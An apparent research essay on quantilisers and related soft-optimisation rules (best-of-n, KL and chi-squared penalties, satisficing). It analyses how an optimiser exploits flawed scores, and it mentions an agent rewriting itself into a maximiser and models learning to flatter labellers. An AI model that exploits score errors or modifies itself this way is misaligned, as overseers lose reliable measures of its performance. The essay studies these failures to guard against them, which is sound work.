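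In the earlier example of rare, large errors, one option in 10,000 scores 20 but is only of ordinary quality. These flawed options all rank at the top. At q = 0.01, the quantiliser samples from the top 1% of options. The flawed options are 1% of that group, so it picks one about 1% of the time. At q = 0.001 it picks one about 10% of the time, and argmax over the whole set always picks one.

Best-of-n picks a flawed option almost every time once n reaches 100,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks one only about 1% of the time, whether it draws 100,000 options or ten million.

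The expected true value is about 2.6 at q = 0.01 and 3.1 at q = 0.001, compared with zero for argmax. The smaller q does better only because a flawed option is no worse than a random one. If each flawed option were worth −100, the expected value would be about 1.6 at q = 0.01 and −6.9 at q = 0.001.

### Why no other rule does better

Perhaps a cleverer rule could offer the same protection and a higher average score. Taylor proved that none can.

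Suppose a rule P guarantees that, for every possible cost function, the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times its level under the reference distribution γ. One possible cost function assigns a cost of 1 to a single option a and 0 to the others. The expected cost is then P(a) under the rule and γ(a) under the reference, so the guarantee requires P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. The same argument applies to every option, so the rule can make no option more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does. Conversely, any rule that stays within this limit has the guarantee.

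A quantiliser gets the highest average score possible within those limits because it fills the options to their limits in order, starting with the highest-scoring, until it has assigned all the probability. In the hospital example with q = 0.5, the limits from the top of the table down are 2%, 18%, 60%, 80% and 40%. Filling the first three options uses 80% of the probability, and the remaining 20% goes to reminders. Any rule with a lower average score must give probability to some option while a higher-scoring one is still below its limit, so moving some of that probability to the higher-scoring option would raise the average.

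This makes the quantiliser the best rule for a designer who knows nothing about where the hidden costs lie. A designer who knew that only striking patients off was harmful could ban it and take the maximum of the remaining options, which would give a true value of 8, well above anything the quantiliser achieves here. Guarding against every cost function, including many that nobody would find plausible, lowers the designer's score.

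### The worst goal that fits the evidence

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of posts on the subject, dates Taylor's second account of the rule to January 2016. In this version, the designer doesn't know the true goal V but knows that the score is close to it on average under the reference:

Eγ[ |U − V| ] ≤ k

The designer wants the rule P with the highest expected true value in the worst case, over all goals that satisfy this condition.

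To find the worst case, imagine an opponent who sees P and then chooses V. The total error allowed is k, and the opponent has no reason to spend any of it on making options better than their scores. Making option a worse by an amount x uses up γ(a) · x of the allowance and lowers the expected true value by P(a) · x. The opponent therefore does the most damage by spending everything on the option with the highest density ratio, which gives

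worst-case EP[V] = EP[U] − k · max P(a)/γ(a)

Among rules whose highest density ratio is 1/q, the q-quantiliser has the highest average score. So for any rule, some quantiliser does at least as well in the worst case. In the hospital example with k = 0.5, the best quantiliser has q = 0.4 and a worst-case true value of 4.8. If its worst-case true value were negative and doing nothing were worth zero, the designer should have the system do nothing.

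The weekend clinics example shows how the quantiliser benefits from spreading its choices. At q = 0.1, it is ten times as likely as the managers to choose clinics, and also ten times as likely to strike patients off, so the opponent can cause an expected loss of 5 by targeting either option. Argmax always chooses a single option, so the opponent can use its whole allowance on that one.

This second reading allows errors in both directions, because absolute values can't cancel. A limit on the plain average error would be much weaker. Suppose 10% of options are overrated by 9 and the other 90% underrated by 1. The average error under γ is zero. But if the overrated options have the highest scores, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 always picks an overrated one and loses 9.

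Carey works out the general rule. If the error averages at most k under the reference and no option is worth more than b above its score, then

EQ[V] ≥ EQ[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q

If b has no limit, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee. Every other rule makes some option A more likely than the reference does and some option B less likely. If A is terrible and B is wonderful, by amounts that cancel under γ, the rule's loss can be arbitrarily large. In the opposite case, options can be far better than their scores but worse only by a limited amount. Carey shows that either argmax or imitation then gives the best guarantee, and that no rule in between improves on both.

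So a designer can rely on the k/q bound only if they have some reason to think that overrated and underrated options aren't cancelling out in the average. In his post *When to use quantilization*, Carey doubts that this holds for a fully general autonomous agent, whose actions could do enormous good as well as enormous harm. He thinks it might hold for narrower tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and where people express everything important through either the score or their demonstrations.

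### Penalising unusual options and then maximising

A more obvious way to avoid strange options is to deduct points for strangeness and then take the maximum. For example, the system could pick the option with the highest value of

U(a) + λ · log γ(a)

The logarithm is negative, and very negative for improbable options, so a larger λ means a heavier penalty.

In the hospital example, this rule strikes patients off when λ is below about 4.41, sends them to other hospitals when λ is between that value and about 7, and sends reminders when λ is higher. At λ = 4.4 the system strikes patients off every time, 100 times as often as the managers do, but at λ = 4.5 it never does. A designer who doesn't know that the top option is overrated can't tell which side of the 4.41 threshold is safe.

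The λ needed also depends on the size of the error. If striking patients off scored 25 instead of 20, λ would have to exceed 5.9 to prevent that choice. The quantiliser uses only the ranking, so at q = 0.1 it chooses this option 10% of the time whether the score is 20 or 20 million.

The penalised rule still picks a single option with probability 1, so the density ratio is 1/γ(a), which is very large when each option is rare under γ. Where options form a continuum, such as steering angles, any exact value typically has probability zero under γ, and the ratio has no bound. Carey points out that this applies to every method that picks a single action by a weighted sum of score and imitation. He adds in *When to use quantilization* that alternating between imitation and optimisation steps can lead to the same result.

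This worst case is too pessimistic in one respect, because hidden costs rarely fall on one text and spare others that are nearly identical. Drawing one ordinary text from γ and using it every time would also produce an enormous density ratio, yet it would probably be harmless. It is more realistic to compare how often the rule and the reference choose any text with a given flaw. The penalised rule can still do badly on this comparison. If one text in 10,000 has a flaw that inflates its score by more than the penalty takes away, the rule will choose a flawed text every time, 10,000 times as often as the reference does.

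Raising λ far enough would prevent this, but the score would then stop mattering and the rule would pick the single most probable option under γ, which can be atypical. For more than half of the sentences in Stahlberg and Byrne's translation test, that option would be an empty translation. A quantiliser with q = 1 draws typical translations instead.

A KL penalty like the one Stiennon and colleagues used in training works differently, because it applies to a whole distribution and the optimal distribution still spreads probability over many options.

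Penalties for unusual options are still used. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a version for best-of-n, in which the system samples N responses, subtracts a penalty from each one's reward model score, and picks the response with the highest result. The penalty is meant to be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. If it lowers the score of every overrated response to that response's true value or below, while hardly affecting good ones, it should remove the incentive to exploit the score.

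Selecting on the penalised score favours responses whose penalty is too low as well as those whose score is too high. Because the system chooses among N draws from the model, it can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was under the model. That bound comes from the sampling, so it would disappear if a stronger search maximised the penalised score directly.

### Accepting anything good enough

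MIRI presents quantilisation as a formal version of *satisficing*, which means choosing an option that is good enough without looking for the best. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces the term to Herbert Simon, who in 1955 described an agent that searches until it finds an alternative that meets its "aspiration level". The paper's survey of later research finds that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the risks are known, but can be highly effective under uncertainty.

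A threshold is an incomplete safety measure because it sets a minimum score without limiting how strange the accepted option may be. In the hospital example, three options score at least 5, and one of them is striking patients off.

A satisficer's choice among the three depends on how it searches. If it considers options the way managers do and accepts the first that passes, it strikes patients off 1 time in 40, because that option makes up 1% of the 40% that pass. This is equivalent to a quantiliser with q = 0.4. If it considers options from the highest score down, it makes the same choice as argmax. People who satisfice are probably fairly safe because ordinary ideas occur to them first, but a machine that searches differently would not have that protection.

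Armstrong identified a related problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer that can rewrite itself may find that becoming a maximiser is the easiest way to reach its target, because a maximiser's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's.

A commenter on his post describes an agent that wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine, which it can turn down to get ten. A satisficer would accept the nine and so can expect only 8.5, while a maximiser would hold out for ten and can expect nine. The agent therefore meets its target only if, before the show, it becomes a maximiser or commits to acting like one.

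Other commenters objected that a satisficer whose target is already within reach has no need to change. It doesn't, but the rule still allows it to become a maximiser, because that would also meet its target. Another suggestion was to build the limit into the goal, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. Armstrong regards this as an ordinary maximiser with a bounded goal. Such an agent could still put great effort into becoming slightly more certain that it has nine, for instance by counting them repeatedly.

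*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* documents later work on this family of rules. The project, SatisfIA, designs agents to fulfil goals stated as constraints instead of maximising a function.

A quantiliser has some protection against turning into a maximiser. MIRI points out that maximising isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise, though it may be a good way to satisfice. If people would hand a task over to an unrestricted maximiser only once in a million times, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will do so at most once in 10,000 times, however well the maximiser would score. This protection depends on handing over being rare under γ. People who plan delivery routes run optimisation software every day, so a quantiliser that imitated them would run it too.

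## How much score a cap gives up, and how strict to make it

A smaller q raises a quantiliser's expected score, but it also raises the hidden cost that the designer has to allow for. If hidden costs average k under the reference distribution, the guaranteed true value is

G(q) = EQ[U] − k/q

Suppose k is 0.02 and scores under the reference follow a standard normal distribution, so an ordinary option scores 0 on average.

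| q | Expected score | Worst-case hidden cost (k/q) | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 20.00 | −16.6 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.9 to the expected score and 1.8 to the worst-case loss. Lowering it further to 0.001 adds 0.7 to the score and 18 to the loss. The guarantee is negative for any q below about 0.007. The best of a million draws would score about 4.9, so a designer who chooses q = 0.05 gives up more than half of the score a heavy search could reach.

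### The best fraction

The top fraction contributes S(q) = q · EQ[U] to the reference distribution's average score, so the guarantee is G(q) = (S(q) − k)/q. Lowering the cut-off slightly adds a little probability, dq, to the top fraction from options that score t. The numerator rises by t · dq and the denominator by dq. This raises G if t is above G and lowers it if t is below, just as a new exam mark raises a student's average only if it is higher than that average. So at the best q, the guarantee equals the score at the cut-off.

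Setting G(q) = t and rearranging gives an equation for the cut-off:

Eγ[max(U − t, 0)] = k

In words, the amount by which options exceed the cut-off, counting zero for those below it, averages k over the whole reference distribution. A designer who has k and a large sample of ordinary scores can solve this numerically. For the normal example, t is 1.66 and q is about 0.048. In the hospital example with k = 0.5, t is 4.8, because 0.01 × 15.2 + 0.09 × 3.2 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.5. That matches the worst-case value found earlier, at q = 0.4. (With so few options, t falls between the last score included, 5, and the first one excluded, 3.)

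The answer depends heavily on k:

| k | Best q | Expected score | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 0.048 | 2.08 | 1.66 |
| 0.002 | 0.0062 | 2.82 | 2.50 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00074 | 3.45 | 3.18 |

If the score is nearly flat, selection gains too little to cover the risk. Imitation (q = 1) has the best guarantee exactly when the average score exceeds the lowest score by no more than k. The limit q → 0 is never best when k is positive, the average score is finite and each option is individually rare, because S(q) then shrinks to zero as q does while k stays fixed, so the guarantee falls without limit.

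*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a related result called "Goldilocks' Law". For any amount of information about the true reward, however small, there is a score carrying that much information that an agent can optimise to improve on present performance, provided its capabilities are constrained enough. The result establishes only that such a score exists, so a designer still has to work out how much to constrain the agent for a particular score.

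### Estimating k

Underestimating k lowers the guarantee more than overestimating it does. Suppose the true k is 0.02. A designer who believes it is 0.002 picks q = 0.0062 and expects a guarantee of 2.50, but the real guarantee is −0.40. A designer who believes it is 0.2 picks q = 0.31 and gets a guarantee of 1.07, which is 0.59 below the best available.

A designer can also easily underestimate k, because it may come almost entirely from rare disasters. If one ordinary option in 5,000 does hidden harm of 100 and the rest do none, k is 0.02. A designer who checks 1,000 ordinary options has an 82% chance of seeing no disasters. The designer would then estimate k as zero, and maximising would be optimal under the formula. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster, the designer would have to check about 15,000 options.

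A more careful designer would use an upper limit on k. With 95% confidence, 1,000 clean checks rule out only disaster rates above about 3 in 1,000. If the loss from any option is at most 100, k could still be 0.3. The best q is then about 0.41, with a guarantee of 0.22. If there is no limit on the loss, no number of clean checks can set an upper limit on k.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in a model with one good output and K bad ones. An automatic judge overrates the bad outputs, which together have probability ε under the starting model. Experts label a sample of outputs, and each label corrects the judge's score for that output only. With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the paper's theorem implies that after 1.8 million labels on ordinary outputs, there is still at least a 95% chance that enough bad outputs remain uncorrected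 for heavy optimisation to end up on them. About 20,000 labels are enough if the experts label outputs from a distribution designed to cover whatever an optimised model might favour. In practice, a correction to one output usually carries over to similar ones, so real judges should need fewer labels.

The same idea helps with a quantiliser. If all the disasters in the earlier example score in the top 1%, they make up one in 50 of the options there, so about 150 random checks within that group give a 95% chance of finding one. The average hidden harm in the top 1% is also exactly the expected hidden harm from a quantiliser with q = 0.01, so the designer doesn't need the k/q bound. But moving to q = 0.001 later would require new checks.

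Even a good estimate of k can go out of date. A discussion under *When to use quantilization* gives the example of a school that hires at random from the teachers whose pupils' test scores pass a threshold. This works if the amount of "counterfeit performance" among teachers is fixed and finite. If teachers learn how the school chooses, they may all exploit the tests as far as they can, and k can then change from the value the school measured.

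### Which errors the formula assumes

As Carey showed, the best rule depends on what the designer can assume about errors.

| What the designer knows about errors | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Options can only be worse than they score, by k on average | Quantiliser, with q from the formula |
| The same, but the score is nearly flat | Imitation |
| Options can be much better than they score, but worse by at most L | Argmax or imitation, whichever guarantees more |
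| No limit in either direction | Imitation |

When losses are bounded, maximising guarantees at least the highest score minus L, and imitation guarantees at least the average score minus k. In the hospital example these are 20 − L and 3.1, so maximising has the better guarantee if no option can be more than 16.9 worse than its score. Striking patients off is 50 worse, so a designer who set L correctly would choose imitation. No mixture of the two rules beats the better of the two guarantees, because a mixture's guarantee is a weighted average of theirs.

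The last row of the table is discouraging for ambitious uses. Some hospital managers who appear to change nothing might be spending their time on infection control, which saves lives but doesn't shorten the waiting list. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 never picks that option, so it loses a benefit that neither U nor the bound on hidden cost includes. Imitation keeps the benefit because it reproduces everything people do, in the same proportions. Carey adds that imitating human reasoning could basically only produce a system that thinks faster than people, not better.

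For the narrower tasks where the first row might apply, Carey also requires that the system not make large unseen benefits less frequent. In 2019 he thought it was still unclear whether any realistic and important tasks qualify.

### Whether to drop the very top

A quantiliser keeps the highest-scoring options, which seems odd if they are the most suspicious. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilisers, suggests sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of from the top tenth. Another commenter doubts that this would help much, since that band would usually contain bad options too.

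The second commenter is right under the k/q bound. Sampling from the top 5% and sampling from the 5% just below the top 1% both make the eligible options 20 times as likely as the reference does, so an opponent who can place hidden costs anywhere can inflict an expected loss of 0.4 on either rule. Leaving out the top 1% therefore gives no extra protection, and it lowers the average score from 2.06 to 1.85 and the guarantee from 1.66 to 1.45.

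Cutting off the top makes sense when the designer knows that the score is much less reliable there. Suppose the limit of k = 0.02 covers only the lower 99% of options, and those in the top 1% may be worth as little as −10. Picking from the top 5% then guarantees an average of only about −0.87, because a fifth of the picks could be worth −10. Picking from the band that leaves out the top 1% still guarantees 1.45. A limit of 0.02 on the average error across all options would have ruled this case out, because errors that large on 1% of options would alone add 0.13 to the average. The standard quantiliser keeps the top because its closeness assumption already limits how bad the top can be.

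A designer who knew the full distribution of errors wouldn't need to randomise. They could calculate which score has the highest expected true value and pick an option with that score. But this can work badly if they underestimate how common errors are. Suppose true value is standard normal and the score matches it exactly, except for one option in 10,000, whose score is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The best score to aim for is about 4.2, where expected true value is 3.95. If one option in 100 is actually flawed, aiming for 4.2 gives an expected true value of only 0.58, while aiming for 3.1 would give 2.77.

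Another variant accepts every option whose score is within some margin of the maximum, however improbable the option is. In the hospital example, only striking patients off the list scores within 10% of the maximum, so a 10% margin gives the same result as argmax. The variant works better if the designer caps the score at a level that many ordinary options reach, such as the score for making one paperclip. Those options then tie for the maximum, and the choice among them follows the reference distribution. None of these variants helps if every high-scoring option has a high hidden cost, because the flaw is then in the score itself.

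### Setting q from the score's measured quality

Developers already measure how well a score predicts held-out data. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes using that measurement to decide how hard an agent may optimise. The agent has a probability distribution over each option's true value, rather than a single number. The loss on an option is −log of the density that this distribution gives to the option's true value, so the loss is large when the true value was very unlikely under the distribution.

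A *generalisation bound* is an upper limit B on the average loss over ordinary options. Gillen adds a constant C so that the loss can't be negative, which lets it take the place of hidden cost in the quantiliser's proof. For any rule that makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does,

EQ[loss] + C ≤ (B + C)/q

The agent considers every assignment of true values that satisfies this inequality and picks the rule with the best worst case. A more accurate score has a smaller B, so the agent can optimise more strongly. The best rule is often a quantiliser, but sometimes it leaves out the highest-scoring options. If an option's value is so uncertain that almost anything is plausible, the option could be worthless without adding much to the loss, so including it does little to improve the worst case. The agent does better to shift probability from that option to a lower-scoring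 one whose value is more certain.

Gillen describes the inequality as "usually a loose upper bound". With made-up values of B = 0.5 and C = 1.5, it limits the average loss to 2.5 at q = 0.5 and 18.5 at q = 0.1. A loss of 18.5 corresponds to a density of about one in 100 million, so at q = 0.1 the inequality rules out almost nothing. Gillen accepts this because stronger optimisation selects for overrated options, which should bring the real loss closer to the limit. I'm only partly convinced, because his inequality allows for the worst possible errors and the selected options may have much milder ones.

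B can also be loose. Gillen mentions a program that classifies handwritten digits with an estimated true error rate of 1.8%, for which a theoretical bound is about 16%. Held-out data can give a tighter figure. He also concedes that if the reference were a uniform distribution over plans, useful plans would be so rare that the agent would have to optimise very hard, and the bound would have to be extremely good.

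One commenter objected that nearly every way of restraining an optimiser, including a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem, so a proof of optimality matters only if that problem resembles the one people face. Gillen agreed. Another commenter said that the method limits the damage from Goodhart's Curse without removing it, and that developers will always be tempted to allow a little more optimisation. Gillen agreed again but hoped that a q derived from theory would be less tempting to adjust than one set by hand. A third argued that classical learning theory, which such bounds rely on, wrongly predicts that neural networks will overfit.

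Gillen has since written that most of his work from before mid-2023 no longer represents his views on how difficult alignment is. His early optimism about the method therefore shouldn't count for much, though the mathematics still holds. A follow-up project, described in *AISC team report* (2023), set out to investigate variations of the quantiliser.

A score can also have a low average loss on ordinary options but large errors on the few that matter. Bakshi and Bose (2026) therefore measure a robot planner's scoring errors on the plans it is choosing among, using 100 pairs of plans ranked by true performance. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, they prove that no rule can guarantee an improvement if the designer knows only a limit on how much the errors vary across those plans, and that limit is at least as large as the variation in the scores. The planner should then not search at all. The pair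 comparisons can't detect a bias that the score shares with the person who ranks the plans.

### What a designer should expect, as opposed to what is guaranteed

G(q) is the expected true value when hidden costs are distributed in the most damaging way. In the first table, every guarantee would be exact if the top 0.1% of options had an average hidden cost of 20 and all the others had none. If hidden costs were unrelated to the score, they would average 0.02 at any q. Expected true value would then be 2.04 at q = 0.05 and 3.35 at q = 0.001, where the guarantee is −16.6.

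The gap is even wider for ordinary noise. In the normal model with independent errors, if scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with true value, the errors average 0.35 in absolute size. A designer who knows only that average gets the best guarantee, 0.11, by sampling from the top 46%, where expected true value is 0.70. At q = 0.001, expected true value is 2.73, but the guarantee is about −344. A designer who knew that the errors were independent and normal would choose the highest-scoring option.

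Bakshi and Bose report that their worst-case rule was the safest fix they tested, but "cautious where search helps". The best q for the guarantee is therefore sensible when the designer knows little about the errors and a disaster would be unacceptable, but too strict when there is good evidence that the errors are mostly noise.

The guarantee changes slowly near its peak, so a designer can relax the cap somewhat without losing much protection. In the first example, lowering q from 0.05 to 0.02 reduces the guarantee from 1.66 to 1.42, but raises expected true value from 2.04 to 2.40 if hidden costs are unrelated to the score.

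## Capping the number of samples or the distance from the reference

A quantiliser directly limits how many times likelier any option can become. Developers of language models more often cap the number of samples in best-of-n, or penalise a model during training for moving away from its starting point. These caps also act on the density ratio

w(a) = P(a) / γ(a)

where P is the choice rule and γ is the reference distribution, but they measure it differently:

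- The largest ratio is the highest value of w over all options.
- Chi-squared divergence, χ² = Eγ[(w − 1)²], is the variance of w under the reference.
- KL divergence, KL = EP[log w], is the average logarithm of w over the rule's own choices. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

If the rule simply copies the reference, w is 1 everywhere and both divergences are zero.

The average of w over the rule's choices is EP[w] = Eγ[w²] = 1 + χ². An average can't exceed the largest value, and the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so

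KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ log(largest w)

A cap on the largest ratio therefore caps both divergences, and a cap on χ² also caps KL. The reverse doesn't hold, because a rule can have a tiny KL divergence and an enormous largest ratio.

### Best-of-n

Suppose scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. Let u be the fraction of the reference distribution that scores below a given option. If that option is among the n draws, it wins when the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could be the option in question, so

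w = n · uⁿ⁻¹

The ratio is highest at the very top of the ranking, where u = 1 and w = n. Under the reference, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives

χ² = ∫ n²u²ⁿ⁻² du − 1 = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

For the winning option, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

A quantiliser has w = 1/q in the top fraction q and w = 0 below it. Its KL divergence is log(1/q) and its χ² is 1/q − 1.

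Best-of-100 and a quantiliser with q = 0.01 both have a largest ratio of 100, but best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats and a χ² of 49, compared with 4.6 nats and 99 for the quantiliser. Best-of-100 stays closer to the reference because 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) none of its draws falls in the top 1%, so it picks a sample from the other 99%.

If hidden costs average k under the reference, both rules have the same worst-case average cost, 100 times k. With standard normal scores, the quantiliser averages 2.67 and best-of-100 averages 2.51, so the quantiliser scores higher under the same cost bound, as Taylor's proof implies. But it also has a higher KL divergence from the reference, 4.6 nats. Best-of-271 has that same divergence and averages about 2.84, so which rule scores higher depends on whether they are matched on worst-case cost or on KL divergence.

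Gao and colleagues, like many others, used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n to calculate the KL divergence for language models, whose outputs are discrete. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula gives only an upper limit when outputs are discrete. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers and one scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n gets closer to always giving the better answer, and the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and keeps rising with n.

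The formula is accurate when repeated outputs are unlikely. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for long texts. For short answers with few alternatives, it can greatly overstate the divergence.

Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n outscores a single draw from the reference at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit rises only from 99.0% at n = 100 to 99.9% at n = 1,000, while the formula for KL rises from 3.6 to 5.9. Judged by win rate, there is little reason to use a very large n, though the winning score can still increase.

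### The KL penalty

When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually maximise

EP[U] − β · KL

This is the average of the penalised score that Stiennon and colleagues used. The distribution with the highest value reweights the reference exponentially:

P*(a) = γ(a) · exp(U(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Eγ[exp(U/β)]

To check this, substitute the definition of P* into its KL divergence from any other rule P. The terms rearrange to

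EP[U] − β · KL(P, γ) = β · log Z − β · KL(P, P*)

The first term on the right is the same for every P. The second subtracts a positive amount unless P equals P*, so P* is the best choice.

In the hospital example, striking patients off the waiting list scores 20 and managers do it 1% of the time. Under the penalised rule, this rises to 5% at β = 10, 20% at β = 5 and 95% at β = 2. How much this rule limits an option depends on the option's score. If striking patients off scored 40 instead of 20, the rate at β = 5 would be 93%, while a quantiliser's choices wouldn't change.

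The table compares the three rules when scores under the reference are standard normal.

| Rule | Average score | KL | χ² | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 2.51 | 3.6 | 49 | 100 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.6 | 99 | 100 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.33 | 3.03 | 4.6 | 9,999 | No limit |

The third rule has the highest average score possible at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference. It achieves this by making the most extreme options far more likely, which hardly raises the KL divergence but does raise the χ² divergence. If all scores lie within a range R, the rule makes no option more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference, so bounding the score restores some protection.

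Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse a mixture of the two approaches called soft best-of-n. It draws N options and picks one with probability proportional to exp(U/β). When β is close to zero, it behaves like ordinary best-of-n, and when β is very large it picks at random. If scores lie between 0 and R, no draw has more than a 1/(1 + (N − 1)exp(−R/β)) chance of being picked. The largest ratio is therefore at most

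N / (1 + (N − 1) · exp(−R/β))

and KL is at most the logarithm of that. With R = 1, β = 0.5 and N = 100, the largest ratio is at most 6.9. It stays below 7.4 however many options the system draws, so extra samples no longer weaken the protection.

Aminian and colleagues derive upper limits on how far ordinary and soft best-of-n can each fall short of the best achievable true value. The limit is lower for ordinary best-of-n when the score is accurate, but can be lower for soft best-of-n at some intermediate β when the score is inaccurate. These limits don't prove that soft best-of-n loses less in practice, but in a small test with a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large N and softening reduced the decline.

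### Large errors that cost almost no KL

Suppose an error of 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ under the reference, and a trained model raises this to 10⁻³. Its expected score rises by 10. The KL divergence is

10⁻³ · log(10⁵) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.01 nats

That is over 400 times smaller than the KL divergence of the quantiliser in the table. The model gives an ordinary answer 999 times in 1,000, so its true value has barely changed, but its score and KL divergence make it look like a huge improvement with almost no departure from the reference. The departure does show up in the other two measures, as χ² is about 100 and the largest ratio is 100,000.

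Strengthening the penalty enough to suppress the flaw would also suppress nearly all useful optimisation. The best penalised rule gives the flawed answer more than half the time when β is below about 543. At a β of 543, if ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1, the rule can raise them by only about 0.002.

Kwa and colleagues prove four theorems about when this can happen. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every s > 0, meaning that P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows.

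Theorem 1 says that if scores under the reference are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some rule has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t, where c is the desired gain. Every option above the threshold scores more than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average. The KL cost is at most about

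(c/t) · log(1 / P(U > t))

For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the distance from the reference approaches zero as t rises. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the distance levels off. For thinner tails, the distance grows.

Theorem 2 shows that, for distributions that are not heavy-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the average, which returns to its level under the reference as KL goes to zero. With a normal distribution, the average can rise by at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations, or 0.14 for a KL of 0.01. If true value is not heavy-tailed, a rule with almost no KL divergence from the reference can therefore gain almost no true value. Together, the two theorems imply that a score can rise without limit while true value barely rises.

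Theorem 3 shows that a language model could implement such a rule, but not that training would find such a model. The proof multiplies the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on the text's score, then sets the model's next-token probabilities to match the resulting distribution. This works because adding a given token always changes the text in the same way, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

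Theorem 4 is the reassuring one. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value of the best penalised rule grows without limit as β goes to zero. Independence does most of the work. Since U = V + e,

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(e/β)

so the rule reweights true value and error separately. True value ends up exactly where it would if the designer had penalised and maximised V itself. The error only uses up KL. Strictly, the average of exp(U/β) also has to be finite for every β, which requires a tail thinner than exponential.

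Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to make score and KL both grow large than to end at a KL of zero, and true value may then grow as well. They are more worried about developers who hold KL at a fixed target, as some do by adjusting β during training. They consider a model that can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors, and how large those errors are. To raise its score without raising KL, the model has to exploit larger errors and reduce KL elsewhere. Once those errors are large, exploiting them less often would lower the score a lot, so the model reduces KL by lowering quality. The argument is informal, and they present this outcome as likely, not proven.

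The high-scoring text found by the search described earlier would be a poor way to raise the average score under a KL penalty. A model that gave this text in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. Theorem 1 requires errors that are large relative to their rarity, and this text was extremely rare but scored only slightly above average.

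Designers could also clip scores to a minimum and a maximum. Kwa and colleagues point out that this can do harm when the true goal itself is heavy-tailed, as with financial returns. A trading system with clipped rewards can get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Penalising large ratios more heavily

A χ² penalty discourages this kind of exploitation much more strongly. Raising a rare flaw's probability from p to r adds about r²/p to χ². With χ² capped at 1, the flaw with a probability of 10⁻⁸ can't exceed 10⁻⁴, so the expected score can rise by only about 1 instead of 10. A KL cap of 1 would let the same flaw reach a probability of about 7%, adding about 700 to the expected score.

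Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use χ² in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* to address errors caused by limited data. They assume a fixed set of human comparisons between outputs of the reference model. A policy (a rule for choosing outputs) may favour outputs that those comparisons hardly cover. They measure coverage by EP[w], the average density ratio, which equals 1 + χ². If the reward model's root-mean-square error is m on the reference model's outputs, its average error on the policy's outputs is at most m · √(1 + χ²).

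*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* attributes overoptimisation at least partly to existing methods making poor use of limited data, which better methods can improve on. With a χ² penalty, the number of comparisons needed to match a good policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. Without enough caution about uncertain outputs, the number can depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if that policy is bad. A method with the better guarantee also never does much worse than the reference model.

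χPO changes one line of DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a language model directly on comparisons. DPO treats β · log w as an output's score, where w is the output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference. χPO uses β · (w + log w) instead. Suppose β is 1, one output has w = 1, and the comparisons suggest that a second output should score 5 points higher. DPO would make the second output 148 times as likely as under the reference, since log 148 ≈ 5. χPO would make it only 4.5 times as likely, since the first output scores 1 and 4.5 + log 4.5 ≈ 6.

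The guarantee assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve it for more general preferences. The guarantee also covers only the errors that more comparisons would correct. If labellers consistently prefer flattery, a model trained with χPO will learn to flatter them.

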